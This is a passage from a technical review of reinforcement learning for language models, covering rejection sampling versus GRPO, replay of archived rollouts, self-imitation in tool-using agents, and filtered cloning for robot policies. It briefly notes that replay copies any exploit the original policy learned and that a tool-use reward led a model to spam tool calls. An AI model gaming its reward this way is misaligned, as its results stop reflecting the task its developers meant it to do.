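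Both methods used the same problems, answer check and length limit. Each used 19,200 solutions per problem set, except that rejection sampling used 14,016 on the third. The number of updates differed widely, with about 2,000 for rejection sampling on the mixed set and 300 for GRPO. Chaudhry tried nine configurations for rejection sampling on each set and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain rejection sampling's lower scores. GRPO's solutions were longer, and more of them hit the length limit and counted as wrong. Even if every solution cut off under rejection sampling had been correct, GRPO would have led by 6 to 8 points.

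The third set tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from skipping problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect. Chaudhry had predicted that applying the same selection to rejection sampling would close most of the gap with GRPO. Instead, rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower than on the full mixed set, although a difference that size could be noise.

Fresh solutions closed about 30% of the gap. When rejection sampling ran for three rounds on the third set, with the latest model writing the solutions each time, it reached 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The remaining gap could come from GRPO's training on wrong solutions, its 300 refreshes instead of three, or its higher learning rate and larger number of solutions.

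The result is compatible with the near-tie between RAFT++ and GRPO. With RAFT++, the model generated new solutions at every iteration and drew on 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry's main version trained repeatedly on one set of solutions to at most 100 problems. Rejection sampling seems to perform nearly as well as GRPO when the model keeps generating new solutions, but much worse when it trains on a fixed set.

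GRPO made the model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but did not increase the number of problems it could solve given many attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of a sample of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. On the mixed set, 85% of GRPO's improvement in single-attempt accuracy came from the hardest third of the test problems, which the base model solved 29% of the time.

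Rejection sampling had little data on hard problems. They made up 34 of the 100 problems in the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions, or 7%, because Chaudhry pooled all the correct solutions. Limiting the number of solutions per problem, as ReST-EM does, might therefore narrow the gap, but Chaudhry did not have enough compute to test this.

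## Replaying the episodes of a finished reinforcement learning run

In Chaudhry's experiment, rejection sampling did much worse than GRPO when the base model had written all the solutions in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead used solutions from an on-policy run. They saved every answer the model wrote during the run, then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate those answers, without using rewards or filtering out failures. On most tests, this copy did about as well as the model trained in the original run.

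The main run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with MaxRL on the Polaris-53K math problems. At each of 1,000 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, so the archive holds 1,000 batches of 4,096 answers. A second run of the same size used Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

### Why repeating the original updates fails

The obvious way to reuse the saved episodes of a finished run is to repeat the run with the same base model, batches, rewards and update rule. If every calculation came out the same, the new model would match the old one at every step, but in practice small numerical differences arise. In one such replay, accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100.

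Sheng and colleagues explain the collapse by splitting the update into two parts. Let $\pi$ be the policy that wrote a batch, $\hat\pi$ the policy in training, and $p$ the original policy's success rate on a problem. Let $\pi^+$ be the distribution of its correct answers alone. Leaving aside the weight that each algorithm gives to the problem, the average update follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r-p)\log\hat\pi(y)\big] = p\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\big[\log\hat\pi(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y)\big]\Big),$$

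which, apart from a constant, equals

$$p\,\Big[-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^+\,\|\,\hat\pi\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi\big)\Big].$$

The first term pulls the model toward the correct answers, as rejection sampling does. The second term, which comes from subtracting the baseline, pushes the model away from the policy that generated the answers. In live training the model and that policy are identical, so the push is zero. Once they differ, the push can make them differ more.

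For example, suppose the original model solved a problem half the time, and one of its wrong answers contains a mistake that no continuation can repair. The next word is either "so" or "thus", which makes no difference to the result, and the original model used each half the time. No correct answer passes through this point, so only the push applies here. If the replayed model has drifted to 52% "so", each "so" in the archive lowers the score of "so" by 0.24 and each "thus" raises it by 0.26, before multiplying by the learning rate. Because the archive contains both words equally often, the model drifts further toward "so". Fresh answers would contain "so" 52% of the time, and the two effects would cancel.

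*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) describes the same drift in live training, where the copy of the model that writes the answers often differs slightly from the copy being trained. Marek and Ryabinin found that training on a fixed archive was stable only if wrong answers were scored as zero, which amounts to imitating the correct ones.

Corrections delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. When Sheng and colleagues weighted each word by PPO's probability ratio, capped at 2, replay worked until about step 600, and then performance dropped sharply. Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering, which subtracts the average drift at each word. It reduced the drift when the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2 was run on GSM8K, but even with both corrections, the replayed model eventually fell behind the original. *Regularized Score Centering*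 (2026) directly opposes the drift by adding a penalty for moving away from the policy that wrote the answers.

Replayed policy gradients don't always collapse. In a test on ImageNet, where the model labels photographs, replaying the MaxRL updates gave results within 0.6 percentage points of the original run. The drift may not have built up because each episode is a single choice of label, with no later words for a mistake to affect.

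### Imitating every answer in order

*Maximum likelihood replay* applies the behavior-cloning loss, $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\hat\pi(y)]$, to all the saved answers. Apart from a constant, this loss is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, the same quantity that the push increases, so training now corrects drift. The student makes one update per batch, in the original order. The first update is zero on average, because the student is still the base model that generated those answers. The second batch comes from a slightly improved policy, and from then on the student stays about one step behind.

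Wrong answers do no harm here because the student is meant to match the original policy, including its mistakes. If that policy was right 60% of the time at some step, 60% of the batch is correct, and the student learns to be right about as often. Replay doesn't favor lucky guesses either, because if a guess succeeds once in 100 attempts, the archive also contains the 99 failures. But if the original policy had already learned to repeat a lucky guess or an exploit, the student would learn to repeat it too.

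The next table gives the gap in percentage points between each model and the original run, averaged over pass@k for several values of k from 1 to 32. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Throughout the run, base model | Throughout the run, replay | At the end, base model | At the end, replay | At the end, last batch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
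| AIME 2025 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.4 | – |
| Knights and Knaves | 49.0 | 0.6 | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Knights and Knaves is the strongest evidence because the original run improved so much on it. On AIME 2025, even the untrained model was within 2.5 points of the run on average, so a gap of 1.1 points is weaker evidence. Replay also recovered the final performance of GRPO and RLOO runs, and of a MaxRL run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

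Accuracy depends heavily on the order of the batches. In reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the student reached the earliest batches. In random order, it leveled off below the original run. The student comes to resemble whichever policy generated the answers it trained on most recently.

The earlier batches may be unnecessary if only final performance matters. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, repeated training on the last of the 1,000 batches came within one point of the original run on all three benchmarks. SmolLM2 needed more data on GSM8K. Its base model was 22.6 points behind the original run, and training on the last batch reduced the gap to 5.2 points, the last five to 3.0 and the last 50 to 0.9. In a maze task, training on the last batch gave a pass@1 of 15.7% and training on the last ten gave 24.7%,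 compared with 25.2% for the original run.

### Finding a better policy and copying it

Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better distribution of answers, and that learning from that distribution takes far less. The original Qwen run generated about 4.1 million answers, and the copy needed only 4,096 of them. One explanation, from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, is that a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is, whereas a written answer gives the student a target for every word.

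The same article reports figures from the Qwen team for *on-policy distillation*, in which a student writes answers and a stronger teacher model grades every word. Distillation raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920. But distillation requires a teacher that is already good at the task, so it does not remove the need to find a good policy first.

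The replay results show that imitation can pass on an improved policy, but in this experiment on-policy training found that policy. The later batches are better than the base model's answers only because rewards had already changed the model that wrote them. Imitating unfiltered answers from the base model would have left the model the same on average. Rejection sampling improves the model by filtering for success, while maximum likelihood replay relies on the improvement made during the earlier run. The experiment does not show that only on-policy reinforcement learning could have found the better policy, since nobody replayed an archive from a rejection sampling run such as RAFT++.

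Replaying episodes can also copy a policy into a different model. Sheng and colleagues trained one student on the last batch of the math run and the last batch of the puzzle run. It averaged 46.4% on six math benchmarks, the same as the math model, and 68.3% on the puzzles, compared with 69.7% for the puzzle model. The best of three methods for merging the two models' weights reached 46.1% and 64.1%. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the larger model's archive did about as well on MATH-500 and another math benchmark as it did when trained on fresh answers from the larger model's final version.

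It is less clear what the model learned during the math run. Training the base model on just 16 answers from the run's last batch raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 57.4% to about 67.6%, compared with 70.9% for the full batch. The model trained only on logic puzzles scored 67.4%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from general habits that a model can pick up from a few examples, perhaps including how to lay out and finish an answer.

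The puzzle run is a better test of whether replay can pass on a new skill. The base model solved 27.4% of the puzzles within 32 attempts, and the trained model solved 94.5%. Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites earlier work which found that at most 1% of the problems on two math benchmarks were solvable only after such training, even with up to 1,024 attempts. It also cites a study which reported that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

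The language models in these replay experiments had between 360 million and 4 billion parameters, and every original run used tasks with answers that a program can check. Replay doesn't require checking answers, but the run that produced the archive did. With a less reliable reward, the later batches would also reflect the reward's errors.

Models with equal benchmark scores can also behave differently on other tasks. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that on-policy training preserves a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does, even when both perform similarly on the new task. Forgetting depended on how far the policy had moved from the base model on the new task. Replay may cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning because the student imitates a policy that on-policy training kept fairly close to the base model.

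*RLoop* (2025) alternates between finding correct answers and training a model to copy them. It runs reinforcement learning for a fixed number of steps and collects correct answers from several stages of the run. It then fine-tunes the starting model on those answers and begins the next run from the fine-tuned model.

### Whether filtering the archive helps

Imitating all the old answers would not improve a model that has finished the run, because the earlier ones would pull it back toward its earlier behavior, as in reverse replay, so a method has to select which answers to use. *ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains the final model on selected answers from earlier in the run, some of which show skills that the model has since lost. In a math run, the model solved one counting problem in 1 of 8 attempts at step 2, 3 of 8 at step 42 and 2 of 8 at step 67, but in none of 8 at steps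 86 and 109.

*ROSS* first keeps only the correct answers. A second language model, GLM-5.2, then reviews their reasoning, rejects answers that contain no sound solution, and marks the sound passages in the rest. Training applies only to the marked passages. The faulty passages stay in the context, so the model being trained can learn to correct mistakes without learning to make them.

The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model. The "mixed tasks" column follows a run of on-policy distillation with several teachers, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems:

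| Training after the original run | Math | Code | Mixed tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 42.1% | 58.4% | 64.2% |
| More of the original training | 75.4% | 42.3% | 59.2% | – |
| All correct answers | 76.0% | 40.8% | 57.7% | 65.2% |
| Correct answers that pass review | 76.3% | 43.0% | 58.5% | – |
| Sound passages only | 77.0% | 44.2% | 62.2% | 68.4% |

Filtering by correctness alone helped slightly on math and software problems but made the model worse on code and mixed tasks. Selecting sound passages helped in all four settings. Part of this gain may come from the reviewing model, whose judgments add information missing from the original reward. Starting from the base model instead of the final one gave almost the same results (77.1% on math), which supports the finding that the archive can replace the original updates.

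In a separate run, reinforcement learning had led a 4-billion-parameter model to repeat its answers. *ROSS* suppressed the repetition and raised the average math score from 52.1% to 63.7%. Replaying the last batch without filtering would probably have reproduced the problem.

Wrong answers can be useful too, if their influence is limited. *REGEN* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a fresh 1.5-billion-parameter model on selections from about 800,000 archived answers to math, coding and instruction-following tasks. Imitating only the correct answers gave an average of 67.2% on five benchmarks. The full method, which uses equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, reached 68.2%. It pushes the new model away from wrong answers, but reduces the weight of each one once the model is less likely to write it than the original policy was. GRPO on the archived answers reached 63.7% or 64.6%,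 depending on how the researchers sampled them.

In the same experiments, training on unfiltered answers from the specialist models gave an average of 65.2%, 2 points less than training on the correct archived answers. Filtering may explain some of the difference, but the unfiltered answers were also new ones from each specialist's best version, whereas the archived ones came from its whole training run.

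On ImageNet, Sheng and colleagues compared imitation with and without a filter on the same archive. Imitating only correct labels gave a pass@k up to 4.6 points below the original run's at larger values of k. Imitating all labels stayed within 1 point of the original run from pass@16 on, although its pass@1 was 56%, compared with 60% for the original. The filter therefore reduced coverage, as training only on correct solutions did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

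Fine-tuning on a small set of correct answers can also work. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Can 1K Fine‑Tuning Replace 100K RL Steps?* summarizes a 2025 paper by Chen, Gao and Wu, who fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on answers from a version trained with GRPO. At most 1,000 correct answers were enough to match the GRPO model on Knights and Knaves, and 496 examples brought the base model to about the level of an instruction-tuned model on MATH. These results don't separate the effect of keeping only correct answers from the effect of using answers from a better policy. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (2025) tested whether correctness mattered when small models learned to reason about code from existing answers, and found that it made no difference.

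## Self-imitation in language agents that use tools

A language agent works in turns, unlike the models in the previous section, which wrote each answer in one go. It writes an action, such as a search query or a piece of code, then reads the result and chooses its next action. An episode can last dozens of turns, and the agent often gets no feedback on whether it has succeeded until the end.

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adapts self-imitation learning to language agents that use tools. Its method, SPEAR, adds a buffer of the agent's own good episodes to on-policy training. SPEAR raised success rates on household and shopping tasks, although the gains over a well-tuned baseline were smaller. It has safeguards against *stale* successes, which are no longer useful because the policy has changed too much since they were collected, but it does little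 about lucky ones.

### Rare successes and expensive episodes

In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, an agent might have to find a mug, wash it and put it in a cabinet within 50 turns. In WebShop, it has 15 turns to search a catalog of 1.1 million products and buy one that fits a description. Without training, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 5.2% of WebShop tasks. If all ALFWorld tasks were equally hard, only 28% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and GRPO would have no successful outcome to learn from in the rest.

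Episodes also take a long time to generate. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions by searching. With 128 questions, eight attempts at each and up to five searches per attempt, one training step can require over 5,000 searches. Generating episodes often accounts for more than 70% of training time, and on-policy methods discard them after a single update.

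Replay should therefore help agents more than it helps models that write a single answer. But it is also riskier for agents, because their success depends more on chance. A search may happen to return the right page, or a tool may fail for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### How SPEAR stores and reweights successes

SPEAR builds on GRPO or a similar method and keeps a small buffer of episodes that did better than their group's average. When the buffer fills, which happened every two or three training steps in the experiments, SPEAR makes an imitation update on the stored episodes along with the usual on-policy update, then empties the buffer. The original SIL instead drew repeatedly on a buffer of 100,000 steps.

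Before imitating an episode, SPEAR recalculates its advantage as

$$\tilde A = R - \operatorname{median}\big(\bar R_1, \dots, \bar R_N\big),$$

where $R$ is the episode's reward and $\bar R_1, \dots, \bar R_N$ are the average rewards of recent groups. It imitates the episode only if both the original and the recalculated advantage are positive. This requires no new attempts at the task.

For example, suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. A single success in a group of eight is 1.75 above the group's average. Its recalculated advantage is 1 if the median of recent groups' averages is 0, and 0.5 if the median is 0.5. The median covers all tasks, so the correction treats a lucky success and a skillful one alike. If we ignore smaller bonuses, SPEAR drops a success only when the median is 1, which means the median group succeeds at every attempt.

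### From trying out tools to repeating successes

Qin and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a code interpreter for math problems. Its early programs often failed, and it soon stopped writing code and reasoned only in text. When they added a permanent reward for using the tool, the model made more and more calls until it ran out of space before giving its final answer.

SPEAR therefore phases the tool reward out:

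$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \mu\,\min(1,\, 0.1\,n) + R_{\text{format}},$$

where $n$ is the number of turns with a valid tool call and $R_{\text{format}}$ is a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting. The weight $\mu$ falls from 1 to 0 over the first 200 steps. Meanwhile, the weight $\gamma$ of the imitation loss rises from 0 to 1:

$$\gamma = \tfrac12\big(1 - \cos(\pi t / T)\big).$$

On WebShop, $T$ is also 200 steps. After 50 steps, $\mu$ is 0.85 and $\gamma$ is 0.15, and after 150 steps the values are reversed. The delay matters because the attempts stored early in training can be failures. If a whole group fails, the attempt with the most tool calls still has an above-average reward and can enter the buffer.

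The delay also slows the fall in policy entropy caused by training on a few successes. Entropy falls most when training raises the probability of words that were already likely and belong to episodes with a high advantage. SPEAR therefore also leaves a random selection of these words, up to 2% of the words in an episode, out of the imitation loss.

Agents can also have the opposite problem, becoming increasingly uncertain when they see unfamiliar tool outputs. Entropy did not settle on most tasks without SPEAR, and it changed more smoothly when SPEAR was used.

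### Gains, ablations and cost

Qin and colleagues added SPEAR to three methods. GiGPO extends GRPO by also comparing actions that different attempts took in the same state. Dr.BoT is their own baseline, which here combines GRPO with a collection of known training improvements. The table gives success rates:

| Method | Model size | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with SPEAR | WebShop | WebShop with SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
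| GRPO | 1.5B | 72.8% | 88.9% | 56.8% | 77.5% |
| GRPO | 7B | 77.6% | 85.2% | 66.1% | 84.6% |
| GiGPO | 1.5B | 86.1% | 91.2% | 67.4% | 79.3% |
| GiGPO | 7B | 90.2% | 94.1% | 75.2% | 83.8% |
| Dr.BoT | 1.5B | 79.1% | 87.7% | 62.9% | 76.8% |
| Dr.BoT | 7B | 92.4% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 84.8% |

The comparison with Dr.BoT is probably the fairest. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same GRPO scores for the smaller model, so both papers seem to have taken them from earlier work. Xu and colleagues say GiGPO was trained for 150 iterations in that work, while SPEAR's settings list 200 epochs for ALFWorld and 350 for WebShop, so longer training may explain part of the gain over plain GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.4 points over Dr.BoT on ALFWorld and 4.3 on WebShop.

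On WebShop, most of the improvement came from self-imitation. Adding it to GRPO raised the smaller model's success rate from 56.8% to 74.2%, and the tool reward added another 3.3 points. On ALFWorld, self-imitation raised the same model's success rate from 72.8% to 77.3%, and adding the tool reward raised it further, to 88.9%. For the larger model, self-imitation alone appears to do better on ALFWorld (90.6%) than the full method (85.2%). But all seven ALFWorld figures for self-imitation alone also appear in the row for the smaller model with GiGPO, so this may be a copying error.

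SPEAR trained two 32-billion-parameter models to use a code interpreter, and they scored 0.5 to 3.8 points higher than with Dr.BoT on AIME 2024 and 3.2 to 6.1 points higher on AIME 2025. Self-imitation without the tool reward helped on AIME 2025 but slightly lowered scores on AIME 2024. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a model that receives the grid as an image scored 67.1% with GRPO and 86.7% with SPEAR.

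Qin and colleagues estimate that SPEAR adds 10% to 25% to the computation. The time per training step hardly changed on ALFWorld and WebShop, where most of that time is spent generating episodes. On the math problems, the time per step rose by about 5% for Qwen2.5 and 26% for Qwen3, partly because the models wrote longer solutions and used the tool more.

### ExGRPO and RLEP

In related work on math problems, *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) replays a model's correct solutions during on-policy training. It stores these solutions in a buffer and fills half of each training batch with questions from the buffer. For each of these questions, the model writes seven new solutions, and the method adds one stored solution to the group. Replay starts only once the model solves 35% of a batch, and the method removes a question from the buffer when all attempts at it succeed.

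On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ExGRPO raised the average score over six math benchmarks from 45.3% to 48.3%. The average gain across five models was 3.5 points. When stored questions made up 75% of the batch, the model did worse than with on-policy training alone.

Some of the differences between settings may be noise. ExGRPO is meant to favor questions of medium difficulty, but its formula favors them only slightly. A set of questions that the model solves one time in eight gets 93% as much weight as a set it solves half the time. In one test, Zhan and colleagues changed the formula, which raised this figure only to 97%, but the math average fell by about 2 points.

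*RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) takes its successes from an earlier, finished run. The trained model writes 64 answers to each question, and the correct ones go into a fixed pool. Training then starts again from the base model, with 16 new answers and two stored ones per question. RLEP's best scores were 39.9% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.2% and 19.8% in the first run. It matched the first run's best AIME 2024 score after 135 steps instead of 380, but the 135 steps don't include the first run itself. Adding failed answers to the pool brought no measurable benefit.

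### Learning from the good steps in failed attempts

Xu and colleagues' Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization (SCPO) uses a successful episode differently. In ALFWorld, an agent may find and wash the right mug but then put it in the wrong place. GRPO would make all three actions less likely, even though the first two were correct.

If another attempt in the same group succeeded, SCPO compares the two step by step. A separate language model, which does not change during training, gives each pair of steps a similarity score $M$ between 0 and 1. A step in the failed attempt that closely matches a step in the successful one earns the credit

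$$\frac{\max(0,\, M - \lambda)}{1 - \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed minimum. Each step of the successful attempt can give credit only once, and only if it lies beyond those already matched. Washing the mug again and again therefore earns nothing extra. The credit affects only the comparison between individual steps, so the episode as a whole still counts as a failure.

SCPO, which builds on GiGPO, reached 93.7% on ALFWorld and 74.8% on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO alone. The gains were smaller with 7 billion parameters. SPEAR with GiGPO did slightly worse than SCPO on ALFWorld and better on WebShop, but the two methods trained for different lengths of time.

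### Successes that have gone stale

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of stale episodes directly. Let $\rho$ be the importance weight of a stored episode, for a current policy $\pi_\theta$ and the older policy $\pi_\mu$ that produced it. If a few episodes get very large weights, the rest hardly count. The *effective sample size* expresses how many fresh episodes the $n$ stored ones are worth:

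$$\frac{n}{1 + \operatorname{Var}(\rho)} \;\le\; n\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\mu)}.$$

At a divergence of 3, for example, 1,000 stored episodes are worth at most 50 fresh ones. Ma and colleagues assume that the divergence grows steadily with the number of updates, so their method, FreshPER, multiplies an episode's replay priority by $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is its age in updates. With $\tau = 500$, the priority halves every 347 updates.

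They compared on-policy training with two forms of replay that gave priority to episodes with large rewards or penalties. The table shows the best result in each run:

| Task | On-policy | Replay, no age limit | Replay with FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching | 50.8% | 33.6% | 74.2% |
| AIME | 20.5% | 16.8% | 24.2% |
| Sokoban, simple version (score from −1 to 3) | 0.49 | −0.91 | 2.30 |
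| FrozenLake, seen as images | 27.0% | 25.0% | 63.0% |

Without the age factor, replay was worse than no replay on all four tasks. The right value of $\tau$ depended on the task. On Sokoban, $\tau = 1500$ failed completely, but on a text version of FrozenLake it worked about as well as the best setting.

These results are also some evidence that agents gain more from replay than single-answer models do. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, FreshPER added 23 points on the search task but only 4 on AIME. On GSM8K, where the model already scored over 93%, replay made little difference.

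SPEAR's tests on WebShop also suggest that stale episodes hurt training. Enlarging the buffer helped at first and then hurt performance, and imitation worked less well without recalculated advantages. The buffer test does not isolate staleness, because a larger buffer also takes longer to fill and so leads to fewer imitation updates. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) also limits the age of replayed answers and adds a fresh batch to every update, because language models change so quickly during training that even recent answers can be stale.

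ExGRPO and RLEP both reuse stored solutions with no age limit. ExGRPO weights them by a modified probability ratio. RLEP's come from a policy that is ahead of the one being trained, so they are less likely to hold the model back. SCPO avoids old solutions by using only successes from the current group.

### Successes that were lucky

There is much less evidence about how luck affects self-imitation. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that when tools are unreliable, the final reward may reflect chance instead of the agent's behavior. They suggest judging individual steps but do not test this. SPEAR's main protection against imitating lucky episodes is its on-policy training, which includes new episodes where the same behavior fails.

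Zhan and colleagues describe a "snowball effect", in which a model repeatedly learns from correct answers with faulty reasoning. In one case, the model began adding useless blocks of code to its math solutions, which they traced to solutions in the buffer. Solutions whose reasoning a larger model judged sound tended to have lower entropy. ExGRPO therefore replays the stored solution with the lowest entropy under the current policy, which worked better than choosing at random. Low entropy is only indirect evidence of sound reasoning, since it measures the model's confidence, and a model can be confident in faulty reasoning.

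ExGRPO groups each stored success with seven new solutions to the same question, but it doesn't use them to check whether the success was lucky. If all seven fail, the stored solution is 0.875 above the group's average. If five succeed, it is only 0.25 above. When the model can't repeat a success, that success therefore counts most, and its question stays in the buffer. This is useful if the solution was sound but rare. Replaying such early successes kept a Llama model learning where on-policy training collapsed. But the method also reinforces answers that were only guesses.

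RLEP requires at least two correct answers per question, which removes some guesses. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, 64 guesses produce at least one correct answer 47% of the time but at least two only 13% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many unsound answers remained.

FreshPER can replay failures as well as successes, which would help to show when a success was due to luck. But the priority it gives an episode depends on the size of the reward, so it rarely replays a failure that earns zero instead of a penalty.

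SCPO could make luck harder to detect. Suppose one attempt crosses the thin ice safely and others take the same step but fall in. If SCPO compares the failed attempts with the lucky one, it credits them for stepping onto the ice, which weakens the evidence against that step. This prediction follows from the formula, not from an observed failure.

### A steering agent trained in two ways

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared filtered behavior cloning with online reinforcement learning on the same agent task. A 7-billion-parameter model with fixed weights answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They trained a second model, Qwen3-8B, as a steering agent that watches the first and occasionally writes it a short note, for example to stop searching for something it has already found.

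To collect training data, the researchers return to a point in an earlier episode and sample four notes. The search agent continues twice after each note and twice without one. Filtered cloning fine-tunes the steering agent on the notes that led to a higher average reward than continuing without a note. The online method uses GRPO to learn from both good and bad notes, and collects new data as the steering agent improves. It also trains the steering agent to recognize when a note would make a difference.

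The table shows averages over seven sets of questions, with about one note per question. The F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. In the last column, another language model judged whether the answer was correct:

| Steering agent | F1 score | Change | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | – | 47.1% |
| Untrained | 44.5 | +1.84 | 48.7% |
| Filtered behavior cloning | 44.1 | +1.37 | 49.3% |
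| Online reinforcement learning | 49.4 | +6.66 | 53.9% |

Filtered cloning was barely better than no training on some measures and worse on others. Shen and colleagues point out that it learns nothing from the bad notes and that its data becomes outdated as the policy improves.

Luck may be another reason. Suppose a note has no effect, and the search agent gets such questions right 40% of the time. With two attempts with the note and two without, the note will still appear to help 31% of the time, and filtered cloning will copy it. The note will appear to do harm equally often, and online training learns from those cases too, so the errors tend to cancel out. More attempts per note would make the filter more reliable, but each extra attempt requires another run of the search agent.

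The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Better timing is only part of the explanation, because the online method also did better when the steering agent intervened as often as possible. In that setting, it raised the F1 score by 17.1 points.

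## Robot policies trained on their own successful trials

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually first train it on demonstrations from people who operate the robot remotely. The robot can then practice, and the developers fine-tune the model on the trials that a success detector accepts, which is called filtered behavior cloning. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) traces this method to STaR and ReST-EM. It adds that for robots the detector must be reliable and the fine-tuning must not erase the model's general abilities.

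Filtered cloning suits robots for two practical reasons. First, on-policy training needs fresh data, which is hard to collect because real trials are slow and someone has to reset the scene after each one. Second, many VLAs use *flow matching*, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a short sequence of movements. REINFORCE and PPO need the probability of the chosen movement, which is hard to compute for these models. Filtered cloning needs only the model's ordinary training loss, which is why Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose this kind of training in *VLAW*.

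### A null result in robotic chess

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action (VLA) model from the company Physical Intelligence, to move a chess king with a cheap 3D-printed arm. The instruction names two squares, such as e4 and a5, and the model has to find them on the board. A grasp that is a few millimeters off topples the king.

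The self-training experiments used a simulator, with demonstrations from a scripted expert that imitates a human operator's errors and corrections. A trial succeeded if the king ended up standing with its center inside the target square and the arm returned to rest. Each policy ran 1,000 test trials, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

The policy succeeded 32% of the time after training on 1,000 demonstrations and 60% after training on 10,000. Kripner and Straka ran each policy for as many new trials as it had demonstrations, then trained the base model again on the demonstrations plus these trials. They compared the result with a model trained on the demonstrations alone for the same number of updates. This control matters because the details of training also have large effects. With 10,000 demonstrations, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of training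 raised success from 49% to 60% without extra updates.

Besides filtered cloning, they tested methods that keep the failed trials and label each step as positive or negative. The simplest labels every step of a successful trial positive and every step of a failed one negative. Another uses a learned value estimate to judge each step separately, following Physical Intelligence's method RECAP. At test time, the policy receives the positive label, much as a return-conditioned policy receives a high target. These are the results for 1,000 demonstrations after 79,000 updates:

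| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Demonstrations and successful trials (filtered cloning) | 32.9% |
| Demonstrations and all trials, labeled by outcome | 29.8% |
| Demonstrations and all trials, labeled by a value estimate | 30.0% |
| Demonstrations and coached trials, labeled by a value estimate | 34.7% |
| Demonstrations and successful coached trials | 28.9% |

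Filtered cloning scored about three percentage points higher than plain cloning at two intermediate training budgets. At the largest budget, 165,000 updates, it scored 34% and plain cloning scored 32%. Differences this small could be noise, especially with only one training run per setting.

The labeled failures produced no measurable improvement over plain cloning, even when the model received the positive label. The model did learn to distinguish the labels, because its success rate fell from 30% to 24% when it received the negative one.

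In the coached trials, the scripted expert took over whenever the gripper had missed the king or the king was about to fall. The best coached policy beat plain cloning on a hard set of moves (35% to 30%) but did worse on an easy set (46% to 50%).

On-policy training did no better. Kripner and Straka froze the policy and used PPO to train a small network that adjusts each joint by up to 3 degrees, but this did not improve success in any of four runs. The result is weak evidence about how PPO would perform if it trained the whole policy, because such small adjustments can correct the arm's aim but not its general approach.

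The small amount of new data may explain much of the null result for filtered cloning. A policy that succeeds 32% of the time adds about 320 successful trials to its 1,000 demonstrations. At the largest budget, increasing the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to 3,200 raised success by 8 points. On that trend, 320 more demonstrations would add about 2 points, which is too small a gain to detect reliably with 1,000 test trials. The robot's own successes would have to be much better than the expert's demonstrations to produce a clear gain.

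### Gains and losses on other robots

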